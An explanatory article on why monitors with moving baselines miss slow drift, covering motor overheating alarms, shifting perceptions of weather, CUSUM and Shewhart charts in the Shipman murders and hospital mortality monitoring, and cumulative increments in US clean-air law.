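Overheating is rare, so the researchers simulated it, modelling it on a real near-worst-case fault. The temperature at a hot spot rose by 0.62°C a minute until the motor failed at 145°C. They inserted 1,000 such faults into the data under each of three conditions: the real shifts, which all made the motors run cooler; the same shifts reversed, so that the motors ran hotter; and no shift. Each cell below gives the results for hotter, unchanged and cooler motors, in that order.

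| Method | False alarms | Missed faults, out of 1,000 | Median warning before failure, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation after a change | 10 / 9 / 9 | 95 / 61 / 30 | 42 / 49 / 56 |
| Lagged moving average | 4 / 4 / 4 | 95 / 57 / 30 | 42 / 49 / 56 |
| No correction | 189 / 13 / 4 | 58 / 66 / 68 | 49 / 49 / 48 |
| Fixed limit of 130°C | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 15 / 15 |

The correction mattered most when motors ran hotter. Without it, the monitor gave 189 false alarms in about 67 motor-years of test data, or nearly three per motor each year. But the corrected monitors missed 95 faults in that condition, compared with 58 without the correction, because accepting a hotter motor as normal leaves less room between normal and failure.

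The fixed limit missed nothing and almost never gave a false alarm, but it typically left only 15 minutes to react. Tveten and Stakkeland point out that setting it as low as 130°C required detailed knowledge of the motors' history. They suggest running the fixed limit alongside the adaptive monitor.

### Why the update waits four hours

If the moving average included the latest readings, an overheating motor would raise its own baseline, which could hide the fault. The real fault that guided the simulations took about two hours from onset to failure. With a four-hour lag, a fault like that would set off the alarm or destroy the motor before any of its readings entered the average.

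The lag relies on Tveten and Stakkeland's assumption that a change lasting a few hours may be a fault, while one lasting more than a day is a drift to adapt to. They tested only sudden drifts and fast faults because those were the ones they had observed. A fault that takes a week to develop would count as drift under their definition, and the program would adapt to it.

### How far a moving baseline falls behind

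Let xₜ be the reading at step t and bₜ the baseline. An exponentially weighted average moves the baseline a fraction w of the way toward each new reading:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + w(xₜ − bₜ)

Suppose the reading rises by r at every step, and write gₜ = xₜ − bₜ for the gap that the alarm checks. At each step the rise adds r to the gap and the update removes wgₜ:

gₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)gₜ + r

The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

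g = r/w

This result does not depend on the size of the total rise. With w = 0.05 and a rise of 0.01 standard deviations per step, the gap comes within 5 percent of its final value, 0.2 standard deviations, after about 60 steps. After 1,000 steps the signal has moved 10 standard deviations, but the gap is still 0.2. An alarm set at three standard deviations then sounds about once in 310 readings, compared with once in 370 without the rise, so an operator would see roughly three alarms per 1,000 readings in either case.

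Against a fixed baseline, a typical reading would cross the three-sigma limit after 300 steps.

The formula is a special case of a more general rule. When a reading rises steadily, it exceeds an average of past readings by the rise per step multiplied by the average age of the readings in that average. For the exponential average that age is 1/w steps. Leaving out the latest L readings adds L steps to it, so the gap becomes

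g = r(1/w + L)

On the ships, a half-life of eight hours makes 1/w about 693 minutes, and the lag adds 240. The fault alarm starts counting only when the residual is above 15°C. For a steady rise to produce a gap of that size, the motor has to heat by at least

15 ÷ 933 ≈ 0.016°C a minute

or about 1°C an hour. The simulated faults heated almost 40 times as fast. Now suppose a motor under constant load heats by half a degree an hour, starting at 80°C. Its residual would settle near 8°C, and the adaptive monitor would probably stay silent while the motor reached 130°C, 100 hours later. The fixed limit would then sound. The older safeguard gives less warning of fast faults, but it covers the slow ones that the newer monitor adapts to.

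### Unusual weather and human memory

People's expectations can adjust to changing conditions in much the same way. Psychologists and ecologists call a gradual change in what people accept as normal "shifting baseline syndrome", and *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* applies the term to the climate.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. They also used each county's temperatures over the previous 15 years to estimate how past exposure affected the number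 of weather posts.

Unusual cold in cold weather made people post more, but the effect disappeared in counties that had had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Unusual heat in hot, humid weather lost its effect even faster, but that estimate is less precise.

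Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because they no longer minded it. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. Apparently, people had stopped finding the weather remarkable but were no less affected by it.

Suppose local temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and the weather people remember is four years old on average. By the rule about average age, each year will feel about 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 100 years and a total rise of 5°C. Moore and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation with 40 climate simulations under a high-emissions scenario. The warming became very large relative to 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the shifting baseline, and 26 percent of years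 were cooler than people would have expected.

Climate Central (2019) found a similar contrast within a single winter, which was often colder than a 2011–2017 baseline but warmer than the 1880–1929 average.

The number of posts is an indirect measure of what people notice, and Twitter users are not a random sample of Americans. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and they expected people to find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a survey of 1,605 people, gives some support to the idea that extremes are harder to get used to. People who had lived through more record-breaking days in 2022 rated that year's heat as worse compared with earlier years. The effect was less than a hundredth of a point per day on a five-point scale, and the study found no significant effect on belief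 in climate change. Records are measured against the whole past, so recent warm years do not make them easier to break.

### What the remedies cost

A monitor that reacts to slow faults also reacts for longer to harmless changes. The next table compares five baselines on the slow rise of 10 standard deviations in 1,000 readings, and then on a harmless, lasting jump of 6 standard deviations, such as a new fan might cause. Each alarm goes off at three standard deviations of the quantity it checks.

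| Baseline | Gap after the slow rise | How often the alarm then sounds | How long a harmless jump keeps a typical reading over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, w = 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 reading in 310 | 14 readings |
| The same, lagged by 100 readings | 1.2 | about 1 in 30 | 114 readings |
| Slower moving average, w = 0.005 | 2.0 | about 1 in 6 | 138 readings |
| Fast average compared with slow average | 1.8 | almost every reading | about 530 readings |
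| Frozen | 10 | every reading | until someone resets it |

The method in the fourth row works so well on the slow rise because averages are much less noisy than single readings. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so its alarm limit is 0.41 instead of 3.

In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) use two baselines of different ages to monitor a program that sorts data into classes. They compare a weighted average of its recent errors with the plain average of all its errors so far. If errors rise steadily, the plain average falls further behind, so the gap keeps growing. Users can also set the average number of readings between false alarms. This makes an alarm easier to interpret, because five alarms in 500 readings mean little if the detector gives a false one every 100. But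 Ross and colleagues designed the method mainly for abrupt changes.

Another option is a baseline that moves only when things improve. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) compares the running average of each warning signal with the best level it has reached, so slow deterioration cannot shift the baseline. But the best level is partly luck, so ordinary results may later look bad by comparison. The paper's program also starts a new baseline whenever it retrains.

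Slow change stays detectable against a frozen reference for as long as that reference remains relevant. *From Admission to Invariants*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, compares frozen and rolling references in simulations where agents gradually changed which tools they used. A detector with a rolling reference lost the signal as its history filled with the new behavior, while a measure tied to a frozen reference retained it.

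Many designers compromise by freezing the baseline only while an alarm is sounding. Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help*, tested this on simulated radio receivers that learn the normal background level and look for unauthorized transmitters. When a transmitter stayed on for 800 readings, a receiver that kept adapting stopped raising the alarm after about 150, while one that froze its baseline kept the alarm on throughout. But the true background had moved during the freeze, so the second receiver needed about 306 readings to recover after the transmitter switched off. Letting the frozen baseline continue along its earlier trend cut the recovery to about 50 readings.

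Neither version detected a transmitter that raised its power gradually, by 1.8 decibels over 1,200 readings, so no alarm sounded and the baseline never froze. The receivers updated with w = 0.015. By the formula, the baseline should lag the readings by 0.0015 ÷ 0.015 = 0.1 decibels and end at about 1.7. In the simulation it reached 1.73. The version that followed trends did worse, because it learned the transmitter's trend and overshot to 2.01.

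Microsoft's thresholds have the same weakness. The company's instructions, *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, say that the limits come from the last 10 days of data and that "Slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert." Since 2022 the software has excluded long outages from that data, according to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), but this helps only if it recognizes an outage.

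### Comparing whole periods

Much recent work compares a whole window of current data with a reference window, which can reveal changes that no single reading would. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, a 2026 paper on data streams, includes a test in which every data point was normal but some kinds of normal point had become more common. A statistic designed to detect unusual points missed the shift, but several methods that compare whole distributions found it.

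Designers still have to decide how large a difference should count. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection*, a 2026 paper, sets the thresholds for four detectors on data known to contain no drift, and reports drift if any detector responds. Combining detectors this way catches more kinds of change but also produces more false alarms. If each detector had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per window and they erred independently, the combined chance would be nearly 4 percent.

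Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods of handling drift on artificial data with known changes. They scored the retrained programs' predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the better of two learning programs, the 11 methods based on statistical tests or windows averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 after sudden changes, and between 0.58 and 0.60 after gradual ones. An adaptive random forest, which keeps replacing its weakest decision trees, scored 0.94 after both kinds of change. The forest predicted well, but a program can also adapt very well to a fault, and the scores do not measure whether anyone would have learned that something had changed.

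### Asking a person before each reset

A person who has to approve each new baseline can ask why the readings moved, a check that none of these formulas includes. The NRC's 2017 rule for ending a leak alarm worked somewhat like this approval step.

The drawback is the number of reset requests. Tveten and Stakkeland set their fault alarm to allow five false alarms in the tuning data, about one per motor every 11 years. They set the drift detector to allow 200, or one per motor roughly every three months. A ship with three motors would therefore generate about one unnecessary reset request a month. That does no harm when a program handles the requests. But when a person must approve each one, as with NASA's repeated O-ring waivers, an engineer who has approved a dozen harmless resets may not look closely at the next.

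Tveten and Stakkeland mention that designers could also limit the size of the correction, which would cap the total shift from a fixed baseline that the program could absorb. With a limit of 10°C, the program could absorb the observed shift of 7°C without an engineer's approval. The motor that heats by half a degree an hour would reach the limit, and its residual would pass 15°C after 50 hours, when the windings were at 105°C. An engineer would need to approve only the rare harmless change that exceeded the limit.

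## The Shipman murders and statistical detection of slow change

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry thought he had probably killed another 45. During those years nobody routinely compared his patients' death rate with that of other doctors' patients. He was caught because he had forged a will badly.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that nobody had the figures to make such a comparison. Official databases recorded deaths and each patient's registered doctor, but researchers linked them only after the murders came to light, and the usable records began in 1993. According to the Health Foundation, the inquiry also found that the local bodies responsible for family doctors had no monitoring that might have exposed Shipman.

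In 2001 Professor Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the numbers signed by other local doctors. By 1998 Shipman had signed about 224 more than expected for people over 64. In 2002 the inquiry, after examining the deaths one by one, confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

### When the deaths would have stood out

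Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997 to examine when a statistical test could have raised the alarm. The test signalled in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. At least 150 of his known victims died after 1985. Ritchie's review in The Spectator gives an earlier date, 1984, from a later book by Spiegelhalter, but the 2003 paper is the better source.

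A gap of 12 years is plausible because the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Suppose a doctor kills 12 patients a year in their homes, and would otherwise have 36 deaths a year on his list, nine of them at home. The standard deviation of a yearly death count is roughly the square root of its average, so about six for all deaths on his list and three for those at home. The murders therefore raise the total by two standard deviations but the number at home by four.

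*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) tested whether monitoring could work in practice. The study plotted a CUSUM chart of annual patient deaths for each of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Shipman was among the 33 doctors who crossed the threshold when the alarm was set to detect a rise of two standard deviations, and among the 12 who crossed it at four. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into events at an English hospital, his chart would have crossed the threshold about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

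*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the five of the other 11 doctors who worked in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates, adjusted for age and sex, were 45 to 139 percent above the local average. But 37 percent of the deaths occurred in private hospitals and nursing homes, compared with about 10 percent nationally. Two experienced doctors read the records of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care, although in 39 cases the notes contained too little for either doctor to say whether they would have signed the death certificate.

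These alarms were correct in the statistical sense, because the patients were dying at a high rate. A stricter threshold would mostly have made a murderer harder to detect. Better data on who lived in a nursing home would have helped more, though Billett and colleagues caution that attributing a high death rate to nursing homes is reassuring only if somebody knows what the death rate there should be.

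England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If the rest resembled this sample, the stricter setting would have flagged roughly 290 innocent doctors over seven years. Each would have needed an investigation, and Billett and colleagues found their own investigations slow and costly.

### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer who worked at Bell Laboratories, developed the simplest tool for this kind of monitoring in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart is a deviation alarm with the average as its baseline and a limit three standard deviations on either side. Readings inside the limits count as the ordinary variation of a stable process, and a reading outside them suggests a special cause that someone should look for.

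Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001) plotted deaths among women aged 65 and over in Shipman's area on a control chart. Deaths among his patients were outside the limits in 1993 and in every year from 1995 to 1998, but inside them in 1992 and 1994. The excess persisted but did not rise smoothly. Shipman killed in phases, and more often after he set up a solo practice in 1992. His case therefore shows that a lasting excess can go unnoticed when nobody adds it up, but it is a poor model of a hazard that grows in small, even steps.

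The Shewhart chart flagged Shipman as early as 1993, years before the pilot's CUSUM, but that doesn't make it the better method. Mohammed and colleagues looked only at older women, Shipman's usual victims, and their limits made no allowance for unmeasured differences between doctors' patients or for the number of doctors in the pilot. Such allowances reduce false alarms but delay true alarms.

### The sequential probability ratio test and CUSUM

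A Shewhart chart judges each reading separately and then forgets it. The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the evidence for one hypothesis over another. For a doctor, the two hypotheses might be that patients die at the expected rate and that they die at twice that rate. If O patients die in a year when E deaths were expected, and deaths occur independently, the total changes by

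O ln 2 − E

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the year's count is under the doubled rate. If ten deaths are expected, a year with 18 adds about 2.5 to the running total, and an ordinary year with ten subtracts about 3.1. If the designer accepts a 1 percent risk of each kind of error, the test gives an alarm when the total reaches about +4.6 and clears the doctor when it falls to about −4.6.

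The test was designed to stop once it reached a verdict, but a doctor whom it has cleared can start killing later. If the monitors let the total run on, ten ordinary years would lower it to about −31, and a doctor who then had 18 deaths a year would take 15 years to trigger the alarm, compared with two years if the total started from zero. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, warn against charts that build up credit in this way.

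CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves the problem by never letting the total fall below zero. Write x(t) for the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above its expected value. Then

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

and the alarm sounds when S(t) reaches h. The allowance k is subtracted every time so that small random excesses do not accumulate. Designers generally set it at half the shift they want to detect, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends. A second total, with the signs reversed, can watch for decreases.

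Here is an invented series with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The process runs normally for four readings and then shifts upward by about one standard deviation.

| Reading | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
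| 10 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

The alarm sounds at reading 12, the eighth after the shift. A Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm, because no reading came near three standard deviations. The total was last at zero at reading 4, which is a reasonable estimate of when the change began. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) explains that this works because CUSUM in effect considers every possible starting date for the change, calculates the evidence for each, and keeps the strongest.

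### Run lengths for a lasting shift

JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes average run lengths for both charts when they are set up to detect changes in either direction, with limits of three standard deviations for the Shewhart chart and k = 0.5 and h = 5 for CUSUM.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 370 readings | 465 readings |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
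| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart and still gives fewer false alarms. If a doctor has nine expected deaths a quarter, one standard deviation is three deaths. If he kills three patients every quarter, the Shewhart chart takes 11 years on average to detect the change, by which time he has killed about 130 people. CUSUM takes about two and a half years, by which time he has killed about 31. These figures treat death counts as if they followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true. Even a good chart would be a last resort against a murderer, since it needs dozens of deaths before it responds.

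The Shewhart chart detects large jumps faster than CUSUM. After a shift of four standard deviations, it needs 1.2 readings on average, whereas CUSUM usually needs two. Running both takes little effort, and researchers led by the US Food and Drug Administration found that they complement each other in the same way when monitoring medical AI. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), three-sigma limits worked well for spotting single images of the wrong kind, and CUSUM worked well for detecting small, persistent changes in the mix of images.

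Monitoring may also begin when something is already wrong, as it would have with Shipman's records from 1993. Users can then start the CUSUM total at half of h instead of at zero. SigmaXL, another software maker, calculates that this shortens the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4 if the shift is present from the start. False alarms become slightly more frequent, at one in 430 readings instead of one in 465.

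### Slow trends

A trend is harder to detect than a shift because its early readings contain almost no evidence. Suppose the expected reading rises by r standard deviations at every step, so that, ignoring noise, x(t) = rt. The CUSUM total stays at zero until the reading exceeds the allowance k, which happens after

k/r steps.

After u more steps, each reading exceeds the allowance by ru. These excesses add up to about ru²/2, and the total reaches h when

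ru²/2 = h, or u = √(2h/r)

The whole delay is therefore about

k/r + √(2h/r)

For r = 0.01, k = 0.5 and h = 5, this is 50 + 31.6, or about 82 steps. A Shewhart chart with the same fixed baseline would reach its limit only after 300 steps.

This comparison overstates CUSUM's advantage. On a real chart, noise pushes some readings over the limit long before the average reaches it, and does so more often as the trend rises. With independent, normally distributed noise, the average delay falls to about 90 readings for the Shewhart chart and a little under 60 for CUSUM.

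| Change | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift of 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| Rise of 0.01 per step, ignoring noise | 300 | 82 | 3.7 |
| Rise of 0.01 per step, with noise | about 90 | about 57 | about 1.6 |

CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart is much smaller for this trend than for a modest step. During the first 50 readings the trend is below the allowance, so CUSUM tends to subtract more than the trend adds. Later, single readings become large enough to trigger the Shewhart chart as well.

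A smaller allowance makes CUSUM respond sooner to a trend. Setting k = 0.25 and h = 8 gives a false alarm about every 370 readings, like the Shewhart chart, and the delay given by the formula falls from 82 steps to 65. The average delay for a one-sigma step rises only slightly, to about 11 readings.

The problem is worse for very slow trends. If r is 0.001, the formula with the original settings gives 600 steps, which is longer than the 465 readings between false alarms when nothing is changing. Noise will usually set off an alarm earlier. But an operator who investigates will find a change of less than half a standard deviation and may reasonably dismiss the alarm as chance. CUSUM would then restart from zero. To have reason to believe such an alarm, the operator has to compare the average of many recent readings with the original baseline.

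All of this requires a fixed baseline. If the baseline moves, as on the ship motors, the gap may stay smaller than k, and CUSUM then accumulates only noise.

### What the optimality proofs cover

CUSUM has an unusually strong mathematical justification. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reviews the main results. Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no other rule with the same average run length between false alarms has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure, however frequent the false alarms.

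The worst-case delay is the average number of readings between the change and the alarm when both the starting time and the run of earlier readings are the least favourable. This is a sensible standard for a hazard that could begin at any moment, including just after a run of low readings has brought the total back to zero.

Both proofs assume that the readings are independent, follow one known distribution before the change, and switch abruptly to another known distribution. A trend breaks the last assumption because the distribution keeps changing after the trend starts. CUSUM can still detect a trend, as the calculation above shows, but the proofs don't establish that it is the best method for this. They also don't cover a shift of unknown size, since the designer has to choose k in advance.

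CUSUM's advantage can be modest even where the proofs apply. Moustakides and colleagues cite work showing that a well-tuned exponentially weighted average takes about 23 percent longer than CUSUM to detect a sudden shift. That method compares a smoothed average of the readings with a fixed target, so it avoids the problem of moving baselines.

A test built for trends gives more weight to recent readings, where the change is larger. Suppose somebody knows when a trend began. After n readings, an ordinary sum has risen above its expected value by about

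rn^(3/2)/2

of its own standard deviations. If each reading is weighted by the time since the start, which is the best choice for a straight-line trend, the rise is

rn^(3/2)/√3

For r = 0.01, the ordinary sum reaches three standard deviations after about 71 readings and the weighted sum after about 65. The weighted sum gets there less than 10 percent sooner, and part of that gain may be lost when the starting date is unknown. A trend test's estimate of the slope is more useful, because people can use it to work out when the readings might reach a dangerous level if the trend continues.

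### What defeats the charts

Successive readings can depend on one another. An influenza outbreak, for example, can raise deaths for several weeks, so one bad week makes another more likely. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be for independent readings. A CUSUM chart designed for independent readings will then give far too many false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold h reduces them but delays the detection of real changes.

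A lasting change in what is recorded, or how, can look like a real shift or hide one. A doctor who takes on a nursing home will have more deaths without treating anyone differently. At the time of the Shipman inquiry, there were proposals to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors. In a practice with seven doctors, the other six doctors' figures would dilute a murderer's excess deaths.

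The charts rely on an estimate of the normal level, which is imprecise when the record is short. The average of four earlier readings has a standard error of half a standard deviation, as large as the usual k. If the estimate is half a standard deviation too high, a real increase of one standard deviation will look half its size, and the average CUSUM delay will rise from 10 readings to 38. If the estimate is half a standard deviation too low, the chart will give a false alarm after 38 readings on average.

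Taunton and Somerset, an English hospital trust, had 37 infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in one year and 23 in the next. The government used only the second year as the baseline for a series of reduction targets. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 infections, missing its target three years in a row, before infections fell to 17. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues suggest averaging several years to set the baseline, or adjusting it toward the typical hospital's result.

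A short record also limits how slow a change anyone can detect. The delays above are counted in readings, so a trend that takes 57 readings to find takes about two months with daily data and 57 years with annual data.

A chart that ignores decreases gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings. If 27,000 doctors each had such a chart, with one reading a year, chance alone would produce about 29 false alarms a year, even if all the statistical assumptions held.

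English health regulators faced this problem on a larger scale in 2007, when they began monitoring deaths in about 1,200 groups of patients at 160 hospital trusts, which makes nearly 200,000 possible CUSUM charts. The system's designers aimed to keep false alarms below 10 percent of all alarms, because avoiding every false alarm would have required thresholds too high to be useful. In practice, this led them to a threshold that a chart would exceed by chance about one time in 1,000.

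With 200,000 charts, about 200 would still be above the threshold at any moment even if nothing were wrong. The regulators combined groups with few patients, and the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff checked each alert for data errors and unusual patients before deciding whether to contact the hospital. They pursued 42 of the 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008.

The designers also had to choose a baseline for each hospital's deaths. They could use the hospital's own record, but if they updated it from a moving window of past data, the baseline could absorb a slow decline in care. Comparing the hospital with all the others avoids that problem but would miss a decline that affected every hospital at about the same rate.

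Combining many series can help when each changes only slightly. Watson and colleagues simulated ten sensors, of which some or all detected a weak signal. An alarm based on the highest single CUSUM was faster when one or two sensors were affected, while an alarm based on the sum of all ten was faster when three or more were. The designer therefore has to guess whether a hazard will affect a few series or many, or use a compromise such as adding only the higher totals.

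The hospital system's best-known success was at Mid Staffordshire, a trust that had been triggering alerts for several patient groups since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly attributed them to how it coded its records, which was plausible because coding does cause such alerts. The regulator nevertheless opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality, particularly among emergency admissions, and many organizational failures.

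## Clean-air increments and software error budgets as limits on total change

A CUSUM chart adds up small deviations to detect whether a process has changed. A cumulative budget limits the total of small changes, whatever their cause. US air pollution law contains such a budget because each national air quality standard is only a level threshold for the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air. Under these standards alone, where the air was much cleaner than required, companies could build one factory after another until the air only just complied.

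The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged this in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), asking Judge John Pratt to stop the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from approving parts of the states' air pollution plans. Pratt barred the agency from approving plans that allowed "a significant deterioration of presently existing air quality", in the words of Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1972). The Supreme Court split 4–4 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Fri v. Sierra Club*, 1973), which left the injunction standing. EPA issued regulations as a result, and in 1977 Congress wrote its own version into the Clean Air Act. The program is still called "prevention of significant deterioration".

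### Baseline, increment and ceiling

The baseline concentration is the amount of a pollutant in an area's air on the baseline date. That date normally arrives when the first large new or expanded plant in the area completes its permit application. The increment is the largest rise the law allows above the baseline. The national standard still applies, so

ceiling = baseline + increment, or the national standard if that is lower.

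EPA added increments for fine particles, those smaller than 2.5 micrometers, in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010). The federal rule as it stood on July 20, 2026, in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, gives these figures in micrograms per cubic meter:

| Area | Annual average | Highest 24-hour average |
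|---|---|---|
| Class I | 1 | 2 |
| Class II | 4 | 9 |
| Class III | 8 | 18 |

Class I includes large national parks and wilderness areas. Almost all other areas with clean air are Class II. States may move some areas to Class III to allow more growth, but apparently none had done so by 2005, according to law professor Stensvaag's two-part study from that year, *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*.

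Take two Class II areas and suppose that the national standard for the annual average is 9 micrograms.

| | Cleaner area | Dirtier area |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 7 |
| Baseline plus increment | 7 | 11 |
| Ceiling | 7 | 9 |
| Room for growth | 4 | 2 |

Under the national standard alone, the air in the cleaner area could have become three times as dirty. The increment stops it at 7.

All later plants share the same increment. In this hypothetical example, four plants apply one after another to build in the cleaner area, and their pollution is worst at the same spot.

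| Plant | Adds | Resulting concentration | Increment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 7.2 | none; 0.2 over |

The fourth plant adds less than any of the others, and the air would still meet the national standard. But the plant cannot get a permit unless its owner reduces its emissions or somebody else reduces theirs. A separate limit on each plant, say 2 micrograms, would have allowed all four.

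Exempting small sources can reopen the gap. EPA's 2010 rule included a screening level for fine particles. A plant that would by itself add less than 0.3 micrograms to the annual average in a Class II area did not have to show anything further, according to the text reproduced in *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*. Fourteen such plants could together add

14 × 0.29 = 4.06 micrograms

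which is more than the whole increment. A federal appeals court later ruled on the screening levels, so the example illustrates the problem and does not describe current law.

### A budget kept by computer model

Congress expected the baseline to be measured, and the Clean Air Act requires permit applicants to supply continuous air monitoring data, normally covering the year before they apply. In the second part of the study, Stensvaag (2006) found that regulators rarely measured or even recorded the baseline. They had applicants list the pollution sources that counted against the increment and use a computer model to estimate how much pollution those sources added to the air. EPA told applicants in its 1990 draft manual that "no determination of the baseline concentration needs to be made". Stensvaag searched almost 30 years of the government's official notices and found no published local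 ceilings.

EPA had reasons for this. In 1974 it pointed out that readings in clean areas varied widely at random and that most monitors were in polluted places. Nobody can measure the emissions of an unbuilt plant, so some modelling is unavoidable. The method is also logically sound, because if you know how much each new source adds, you can total the additions without knowing the starting level.

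Such a total is only as accurate as the model that produces it, and nobody checks it against measured air quality. EPA's approach to choosing a model made this worse. Applicants could start with a crude model that deliberately overestimated pollution, and move to a more refined one if the plant failed. This saves money, and the crude model's overestimates do little harm. But it means that people look for errors mainly when a result goes against the applicant. If a refined model underestimates pollution, the plant passes and no one has a reason to check.

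Craig Oren, another legal scholar, objected that companies need to know before they build which pollution controls a permit will require. Regulators would take away that certainty if they revised the permit after monitors showed dirtier air than the model had predicted. Stensvaag accepted the point for plants that already had permits, but thought regulators should use the measured result when they judged the next application. This seems a sensible compromise, because it leaves earlier permits unchanged while preventing one modelling error from carrying over into every later decision.

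Stensvaag's evidence is limited to statutes, regulations, official notices and court decisions, and he acknowledges that a full account would require reading tens of thousands of permit documents. It shows that regulators had a poor basis for knowing how much of an increment remained, not that pollution had exceeded the ceilings. The evidence is also twenty years old, though permitting still relies on models. EPA's *Guidance for Ozone and Fine Particulate Matter Permit Modeling* (2022) recommends ways for applicants to show that they will not violate the fine-particle increments.

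The July 2026 rule still builds the baseline from the emissions of existing sources. It requires states to review their plans periodically, and also within 60 days of receiving information that an area is violating an increment. The rule sets no interval for the periodic review, and a state that doesn't measure its air may never receive that information.

### Redrawing the baseline

Until the baseline date arrives, growth in traffic and small sources raises the future baseline instead of using up the increment. Large plants are treated more strictly. For fine particles, emissions from any large plant whose construction began after October 20, 2010 count against the increment, even if the baseline date comes later. In 1978, EPA tried to prevent uncounted growth by setting a single national baseline date, August 7, 1977. A federal appeals court struck down the national date because Congress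 had deliberately tied the date to the first permit application, so that the first applicant would provide the measurements. EPA seldom insisted on these measurements, so local dates still left early growth uncounted and brought little of the benefit Congress intended.

States could also restart the count by dividing a large baseline area into smaller ones. At least 20 states had redrawn their areas by 2005, and EPA had not refused any requests. Massachusetts, for instance, had one baseline date for nitrogen dioxide, December 16, 1988. In 1991 EPA let the state split into 351 areas, one for each city and town. Four already had baseline dates of their own. In the other 347 the count stopped, and any pollution that small sources had added since 1988 became part of the next baseline.

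EPA stated that the change did not increase the increment available in any area. The increment did remain at 25 micrograms, but the ceiling could now rise because the baseline, previously fixed, could move, though only when someone redrew the area boundaries. Suppose a town had 30 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide in 1988 and 35 by the time its first large plant applied. Its ceiling would have been 55 under the old date and 60 under the new one.

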